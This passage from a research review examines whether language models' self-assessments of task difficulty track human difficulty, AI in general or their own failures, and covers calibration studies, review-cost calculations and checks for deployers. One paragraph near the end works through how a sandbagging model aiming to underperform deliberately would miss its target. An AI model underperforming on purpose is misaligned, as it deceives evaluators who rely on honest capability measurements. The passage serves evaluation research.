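These sources show only that models could have borrowed a human scale. Some of the probe results suggest that remembered ratings play at most a small part. The smallest model reached 0.82, though with half a billion parameters it is unlikely to have memorised solve rates for thousands of problems. The words-only predictor has no memory of any contest and still reached 0.72. Lee and colleagues point out that Qwen2.5 can hardly have memorised DeepMath's labels, because DeepMath appeared later, yet the probe's predictions correlated with those labels at 0.85. But the problems and the scale behind the labels are older, so the model could still have recognised the kind of contest a problem came from.

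The reinforcement learning result is also some evidence against borrowing. Lugoloobi and Russell rewarded the model for correct answers and gave it no new text about what people find hard, but the human-difficulty probe did not weaken and in places became stronger. A plausible explanation is that some features make a problem hard for almost any solver, such as how many steps it takes or how many ideas it combines. A model has to represent these features to solve the problem, and a probe trained on students' results can use them.

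Both explanations could be partly right. A model might represent the structure of a problem in order to solve it, and learn from people's comments which structures to call "hard". Human opinion would then have a large effect on its stated ratings but little on its activations. For now, the claim that the ratings come from a human standard is an inference from what training text contains and how ratings behave.

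Researchers could get direct evidence by asking a model what share of students solved a particular contest problem and comparing its answer with the published figure. Accurate answers would show that the model can recall labels, but not that its ratings use them. Training-data attribution, which estimates how much particular training documents influenced an output, could show whether pages about contest difficulty affect ratings more than ordinary worked solutions do. A more decisive experiment would be to train two small models on the same data, with comments about difficulty removed for one of them, and compare their probes and ratings.

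An easier check is to use contests held after the model's training ended, because their solve rates can't be in its training data. If the model's ratings match students' results as closely on the new problems as on the old ones, it isn't relying on remembered labels for individual problems. It could still be relying on how hard the contest's problems usually are, so the researcher should remove the contest's name and shuffle the problems. Even then, a problem's style might reveal which contest it came from.

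## What does each answer mean for trusting a model's self-assessment?

A company that uses an AI agent usually can't check everything the agent produces. If the agent reports in advance which tasks are hard, the company can check its work on those and accept the rest unchecked. How well this works depends on whether the agent reports what is hard for itself or what is hard for humans.

### Which errors to expect

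An agent with human-referenced ratings will warn about tasks that people find hard, including many that it does reliably, and the unnecessary warnings waste reviewers' time. It will also give no warning about tasks that are easy for people but hard for the agent. This error is more dangerous because a person who reads the rating will probably agree with it. The models that Tuck and Verma tested nearly always missed the word "data" in a spelling puzzle, a mistake few reviewers would think to check for.

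Estimates of working time show the same kind of error. In *Can LLMs Perceive Time?*, Garikaparthi (2026) asked models from four families to estimate how long they would take on 68 tasks. The estimates were four to seven times too long, and were often in minutes, as a person might need, for work the model finished in seconds. Newer models do give different estimates for themselves and for people. In *AgentTime* (2026), models estimated how long a task would take them, a frontier AI agent and a skilled human. Claude Fable 5's estimates for the human were about four times as long as its estimates for itself, and for OpenAI's Sol the ratio was about three. Both models' estimates for themselves were only slightly shorter than those for other frontier agents, so they may describe AI agents in general.

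If a model rates difficulty for AI in general, its rating will miss the tasks it does worse than other models. Suvarna, Desai and Elgohary (2026), in *Blind Spots*, asked models for their chance of completing tasks on a computer's command line. For one task, both the small model Qwen3.5-9B and the much stronger GLM-5.2 predicted 88%. GLM-5.2 solved it in 26 of 32 attempts and Qwen in none. Models relying on a general idea of what AI can do would give matching predictions like these. On another task, however, Qwen predicted 18% and succeeded once, while GLM-5.2 predicted 96% and succeeded 29 times. Suvarna and colleagues chose both tasks as illustrations, so the two cases don't settle what the models base their estimates on.

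If models base their ratings on older commentary about AI, new models should also underrate themselves, and some do. In *LADDER*, Yin, Liang and colleagues (2026) had 18 models estimate their accuracy in 20 school and university subjects. DeepSeek-V4-Pro underestimated its accuracy by 68 percentage points on average and Claude Opus 4.7 by 23, although both got over 90% of the questions right. But outdated commentary can't be the whole explanation. Qwen2.5-7B, a much weaker and older model, estimated its accuracy at roughly 86%, compared with DeepSeek-V4-Pro's roughly 25%, so the two estimates clearly didn't come from the same picture of what AI can do.

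Self-referential ratings can rank tasks correctly and still give the wrong probability of success. Suppose an agent predicts a 90% chance of success on tasks it solves half the time, and 70% on tasks it never solves. The order is correct, but anyone who takes the numbers literally will trust the agent too much. A company can fix this by measuring how often the agent succeeds when it predicts 90%, and replacing the prediction with that rate. Replacing the numbers this way does not help if the agent ranks the tasks in the wrong order.

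Some ratings do not follow any of the references well. *SciPredict* (2026) tests whether models can predict the results of experiments in the natural sciences. Models were more accurate on questions that human experts rated easier, but the models' own difficulty ratings were a poor guide to their accuracy. These models would have given more useful warnings if they had reported human difficulty correctly.

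### What the errors cost

Suppose a model attempts 1,000 tasks. People find 600 of them easy, and the model fails 60 of those. People find the other 400 hard, and the model fails 100 of those. A company could choose which tasks to review in three ways:

- By human difficulty, which means reviewing all 400 human-hard tasks.
- By difficulty for AI in general. Assume that other models usually fail 200 of the tasks, and that these include three quarters of this model's failures.
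- By a self-referential rating that flags 80% of the model's failures and 10% of its successes.

The table also shows what happens if the model improves and fails only 40 of the human-easy tasks and 20 of the human-hard ones, with the other assumptions unchanged.

| Model | Rating follows | Reviews | Failures caught | Needless reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Human difficulty | 400 | 100 of 160 | 300 |
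| Original | AI in general | 200 | 120 of 160 | 80 |
| Original | The model's own failures | 212 | 128 of 160 | 84 |
| Improved | Human difficulty | 400 | 20 of 60 | 380 |
| Improved | AI in general | 200 | 45 of 60 | 155 |
| Improved | The model's own failures | 142 | 48 of 60 | 94 |

For the original model, using human difficulty to choose 400 tasks for review is wasteful, but it catches 100 failures, compared with 64 for a random choice. For the improved model, it catches 20, compared with 24 for a random choice. The ratings haven't changed, but the company would now do better to ignore them.

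The self-referential rating looks good here because of the assumed 80% and 10%. If a rating only flags tasks or leaves them alone, its AUROC is

AUROC = (1 + share of failures flagged − share of successes flagged) / 2

This gives 0.85 for the self-referential rating and 0.63 for human difficulty with the original model. Many of the self-assessments researchers measured score closer to 0.63, so a weak self-referential rating can be no more useful than an accurate human-referenced one.

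Whether a review is worth its cost depends on how expensive an undetected error is. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju (2026), in *Act or Escalate?*, work out the rule for an agent that can either act or ask a person. If p is the chance that the agent is right, acting has an expected cost of (1 − p) times the cost of an error. The agent should ask whenever this is more than the cost of asking:

ask if p < 1 − (cost of asking / cost of an error)

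The original model solves 75% of the human-hard tasks and 90% of the human-easy ones. Reviewing the hard tasks is therefore worthwhile if an error costs more than four times as much as a review, and reviewing the easy ones is worthwhile if an error costs more than ten times as much. For the improved model, these thresholds are 20 times for the hard tasks and 15 times for the easy ones, so the company should review the tasks that people find easy first.

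Overconfidence lowers this threshold. If an error is as bad as four reviews, the agent should ask whenever its chance of being right is below 75%. An agent that overestimates its chances by 20 percentage points will go ahead when its true chance is only 55%, where the expected loss from errors is 0.45 × 4 = 1.8 reviews.

### Do models act on their own estimates?

*Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (Barkan, Black and Sourbut, 2025) examines both models' estimates of their own success and the decisions they base on those estimates. In the first experiment, models from the Llama, GPT and Claude families estimated their percentage chance of solving each of 1,140 Python programming tasks in a single attempt. The prompt told them not to solve the task yet and warned that a later failure would be "a very costly mistake". The researchers switched off hidden reasoning so the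 models could not work out a solution before giving an estimate.

Every model overestimated its success rate, but most did better than chance at distinguishing tasks they would solve from tasks they would fail. The more capable Claude models were less overconfident and tended to make this distinction better, as measured by AUROC. The Llama and GPT models showed no such trend, and most Claude models still had a lower AUROC than several models from the other families.

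In their second experiment, Barkan and colleagues offered a model nine programming contracts in a row, each of which it could accept or decline. The model earned $1 for correct code and lost $1 for incorrect code, and its earlier contracts and results stayed in the conversation. They ran 512 such sequences, in which half the contracts were within the model's ability. Accepting every contract would therefore earn nothing on average, while accepting only those it could complete correctly would earn an average of $0.50 per contract offered.

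The models differed widely in how they responded to failure. By the fifth contract, Claude Sonnet 3.5 was accepting only about half of the offers, and its profits rose. GPT-4.1 hardly changed its behaviour and continued to earn roughly nothing. All the models still predicted success more than half the time on average, even though they had seen themselves fail about half the tasks they could have accepted.

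The models that earned more with experience did so mainly by declining more contracts. They became only slightly better at telling which tasks they would complete and which they would fail. A model that accepts every contract gains nothing from ranking them well, but even a mediocre ranking raises its earnings once it declines the contracts with the lowest estimates of success.

Barkan and colleagues also tested whether the models' decisions were rational given their estimates. For each level of accumulated profit, they found the threshold that best separated accepted contracts from declined ones. These thresholds correctly predicted nearly all decisions. The decisions were also consistent with maximising expected utility, where utility measures how much the model values each level of profit. The models lost money mainly because their estimates were too high, rather than because they ignored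 those estimates.

The models' thresholds for accepting a contract were above 50%. Barkan and colleagues interpret this as risk aversion because the gain and the loss were equal. But a model that had learned to discount its own inflated estimates would also have a threshold above 50%. The analysis takes the stated estimates at face value, so it can't distinguish discounting from risk aversion. The prompt also told models to decline any contract they weren't confident about, which may have raised the thresholds.

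Decisions don't always follow stated estimates so closely. *Calibrated Enough to Know, Not Calibrated to Act* (2026) reports that giving agents fabricated evidence about outcomes nobody could know moved their stated probabilities by 3 points and their decisions by 48. A company that checks only whether an agent's estimates are accurate would miss this problem, so it should also check what the agent does.

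In the third experiment, ten OpenAI and Claude models tried to fix bugs in real software, with up to 70 tool calls per task. After each call, they estimated their chance of eventually succeeding. The Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident as they worked. Their AUROC rose at first, because they quickly became confident about tasks they would solve, and then fell as they also became confident about tasks they would fail. Only four of the ten models predicted the outcome significantly better after submitting their work than after the first step. Models that reasoned at length were no better than the others.

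### What the experiments can't show about the estimates

These experiments don't show whose difficulty the estimates reflect. Barkan and colleagues asked each model only about itself, and they had no human results on the same tasks. A model that based its estimates on whether most programmers could do the task could also have been overconfident and still predicted its own success better than chance.

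The contract experiment can't separate self-referential estimates from generic-AI ones. To give every model the same contracts, Barkan and colleagues used 271 tasks that all the tested models solved and 193 that all of them failed. Because the models all had the same result on each task, a model with no information specific to itself could have earned the full $0.50 per contract. Self-knowledge could have made a difference only on the 676 tasks they left out.

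The first experiment included those tasks, so researchers could check, without running any new attempts, whether each model's estimates predict its own results better than other models' estimates do. Human results would cost much more to collect, because the tasks take people a long time to program.

### Accepting work and asking for review

Coding agents from late 2025 had similar problems with harder tasks. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) gave three models 100 large programming tasks. Separate copies of each model estimated the chance of success. One did so before the work began, when it could read the existing code but not run or change it. Another did so after seeing the finished work, and a third after looking for bugs in that work.

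| Model | Tasks solved | Average estimate after the work | AUROC before | AUROC after | AUROC after looking for bugs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 35% | 73% | 0.62 | 0.58 | 0.55 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 22% | 77% | 0.53 | 0.51 | 0.57 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 27% | 61% | 0.64 | 0.55 | 0.64 |

With only 100 tasks, the differences between columns could be due to chance, but none of these scores is good enough to use for deciding which tasks to accept or which work to leave unchecked. Gemini's estimates before the work averaged 99%, so it would have accepted almost every task.

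Asking a second model would not have helped much. For 87% of tasks, the three models agreed before the work began on whether an attempt would succeed, but only 13% of those shared predictions were correct. The models seem to share an optimistic view of what AI can do, so a company could mistake their agreement for independent confirmation.

Looking for bugs made the estimates less overconfident. But it lowered GPT-5.2-Codex's estimates about equally for good and bad work, so it didn't help to find the failures. A statistical correction reduced the average gap between that model's estimates and its actual success rate to 0.01. A gap that small doesn't show that the estimates can help in choosing which tasks to review, because an estimate of 35% for every task would also match the success rate.

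An estimate made at the start also doesn't cover tasks that go wrong later. *AgentAbstain* (2026) is a benchmark of legitimate tasks that can become infeasible, unjustified or harmful while the agent works on them. An agent may have been right to accept such a task and still need to stop.

### Routing tasks to a better method

A model's estimate can also be used to decide how much computation to spend. In *LLMs Can Predict Failure Risk, But Struggle to Predict Which Collaboration Protocol*, Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) had GPT-OSS-120B estimate its chance of solving competition mathematics problems. If the estimate was at least 70%, the model answered directly. Otherwise, it repeatedly corrected its own work, which took more computation.

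On 423 test problems, this rule solved 78.0% using an average of 45,000 tokens. When the model chose a method directly, it solved only 73.8% and used 71,300 tokens. But using self-correction on every problem solved 78.5% with 47,600 tokens, so the estimates saved only about 5% of the tokens for nearly the same accuracy.

The estimates were unusually good, with an AUROC of 0.859. On the same problems, the published difficulty levels, which mostly come from a human scale, scored 0.773. Llama 3.1 70B and Gemma 3 27B scored 0.743 and 0.768 when they predicted GPT-OSS's results. These look like self-referential estimates that predict results better than either human difficulty levels or other models' judgments.

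That interpretation warrants caution. GPT-OSS reached its output limit before giving an estimate in 72 cases, which suggests that it often reasoned at length before estimating and may have been trying to solve the problem. Yang and colleagues left these cases out of its score, while the other models' scores cover all 423 problems. The two outside models are also older and probably worse at mathematics. When Yang and colleagues had Gemma 3 predict its own results on another set of problems, its predictions had an AUROC of 0.787, only slightly better than the 0.765 for difficulty level alone.

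Anthropic's *The advisor strategy* describes a tool that lets a cheaper model consult a stronger one during a task. If the cheaper model decides when to ask, and judges difficulty by what humans find hard, it would ask about problems it could solve alone and not ask about easy-looking ones it is getting wrong. Anthropic's documentation, *Advisor tool*, notes that results depend on the task and recommends evaluating the tool on one's own work.

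### Evaluating what a model can do

Human-referenced answers would mislead an evaluator who asks a model about its abilities before deciding what to test, because they would understate its ability in skills that take people years to learn. DeepSeek-V4-Pro's low estimates show how large such an error can be, whatever its cause. A model's answers can suggest what to test, but an evaluator shouldn't skip a test because the model predicts it would fail.

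Self-assessment also matters if a model deliberately scores below its ability, which researchers call sandbagging. Suppose a model aims for 50 correct answers out of 100. It predicts that it can solve 90 of the questions, but it can solve only 60 of those. If it answers 50 of the 90 as well as it can and gets the rest wrong on purpose, it will score about 33. Barkan and colleagues expect that overconfidence would make current models miss their target in this way, and that evaluators could probably detect it. An accurate estimate of what similar models can do might be enough for a model to hit its target, even without self-knowledge in the strict sense.

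### Checks before relying on a model's ratings

A company that reviews only flagged tasks will never see the failures its ratings miss. In the example of 1,000 tasks, reviewing by human difficulty finds 100 failures and misses the other 60. Checking a random 60 of the 600 easy tasks would find about six, enough to suggest a problem. The company could then collect discordant items and test whether the agent's ratings separate them correctly. Some of these tests should contain irrelevant text, since *Wrong and More Confident* found that it does the most damage on problems models rate as easy.

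Giving a model a record of its measured accuracy can help, but the company should calculate the results itself. When Yin and colleagues gave 18 models their accuracy in each subject, all of them repeated the figures exactly. Three models also had to work out their accuracy from a history of about 400 answers marked right or wrong. GPT-5.5 was off by about 1 percentage point per subject and Qwen2.5-7B by 16. When 30% of the marks were wrong, GPT-5.5's error rose to 28 points. Marks based on users' reactions can be wrong too, because users often accept wrong answers or object to correct ones.

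*Confidence Comes from Experience* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested a more detailed record. After a model finishes a task and states its confidence, the method finds 50 similar past tasks on which the model was similarly confident and calculates the share it got right. The model also reads these cases and revises its estimate, and the method averages the two figures. On AppWorld, a set of tasks involving everyday apps, this raised the average AUROC from 0.72 to 0.86. Because the method needs a finished attempt, it is better suited to deciding whether to review a result than to deciding which tasks to accept.

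The record should be the model's own. Replacing it with another model's record on the same tasks lowered the AUROC by 0.03 to 0.06 on five of six datasets. When Zhang and colleagues compared only questions that the other three models in the study found equally hard, the method still had an AUROC of 0.79, and the models' unaided confidence had one of about 0.74. Both therefore contained information beyond what those three models find hard. Some of that information could come from visible signs of trouble in the attempt, and three models provide only a coarse measure of difficulty.

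Someone or something other than the model has to mark the record. An independent AI judge that was right 91% of the time preserved most of the benefit, but records the model marked itself were worse than unmarked ones. The model's marks were wrong in the cases that matter most, where it was confident but mistaken. Records also go out of date as the model improves. Even with a good record, the model may not be the best interpreter. In Blandfort and Pawar's study, an outside analyst made better use of such records than the model did.

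Recalibration has to be specific to the model and the kind of work. In the study by DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju, GPT-5-mini's behaviour implied an expected accuracy of 80%, close to its actual 78%. But the implied figure ranged from 38 points too low on some loan decisions to 27 points too high on some decisions about toxic comments. A single correction based on the average would have fixed neither error. On the command-line tasks, overestimates ranged from 13 points for GLM-5.2 on one benchmark to 41 for Qwen3.5-9B on the other. *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026) concludes that agents' confidence scores can help rank cases but need recalibration before anyone treats them as probabilities.

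Developers can also train a model to predict its results. *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (2026) reports that such training lowered an agent's average confidence from 0.475 to between 0.08 and 0.16, much closer to its actual success rate of 0.057. Most of that drop came from the agent learning that it usually failed, but the training also made its confidence better at ranking early steps. Success among the most confident tenth of those steps rose from 49% to between 56% and 66%. The training did not reduce the share of tasks the agent solved. After this or any other training on a model's own record, the developer should measure its failure rates again.

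A developer with access to the model's activations could use probes like those of Lugoloobi and colleagues instead of the model's stated ratings, but the probes need the same checks on new kinds of task and after every update.
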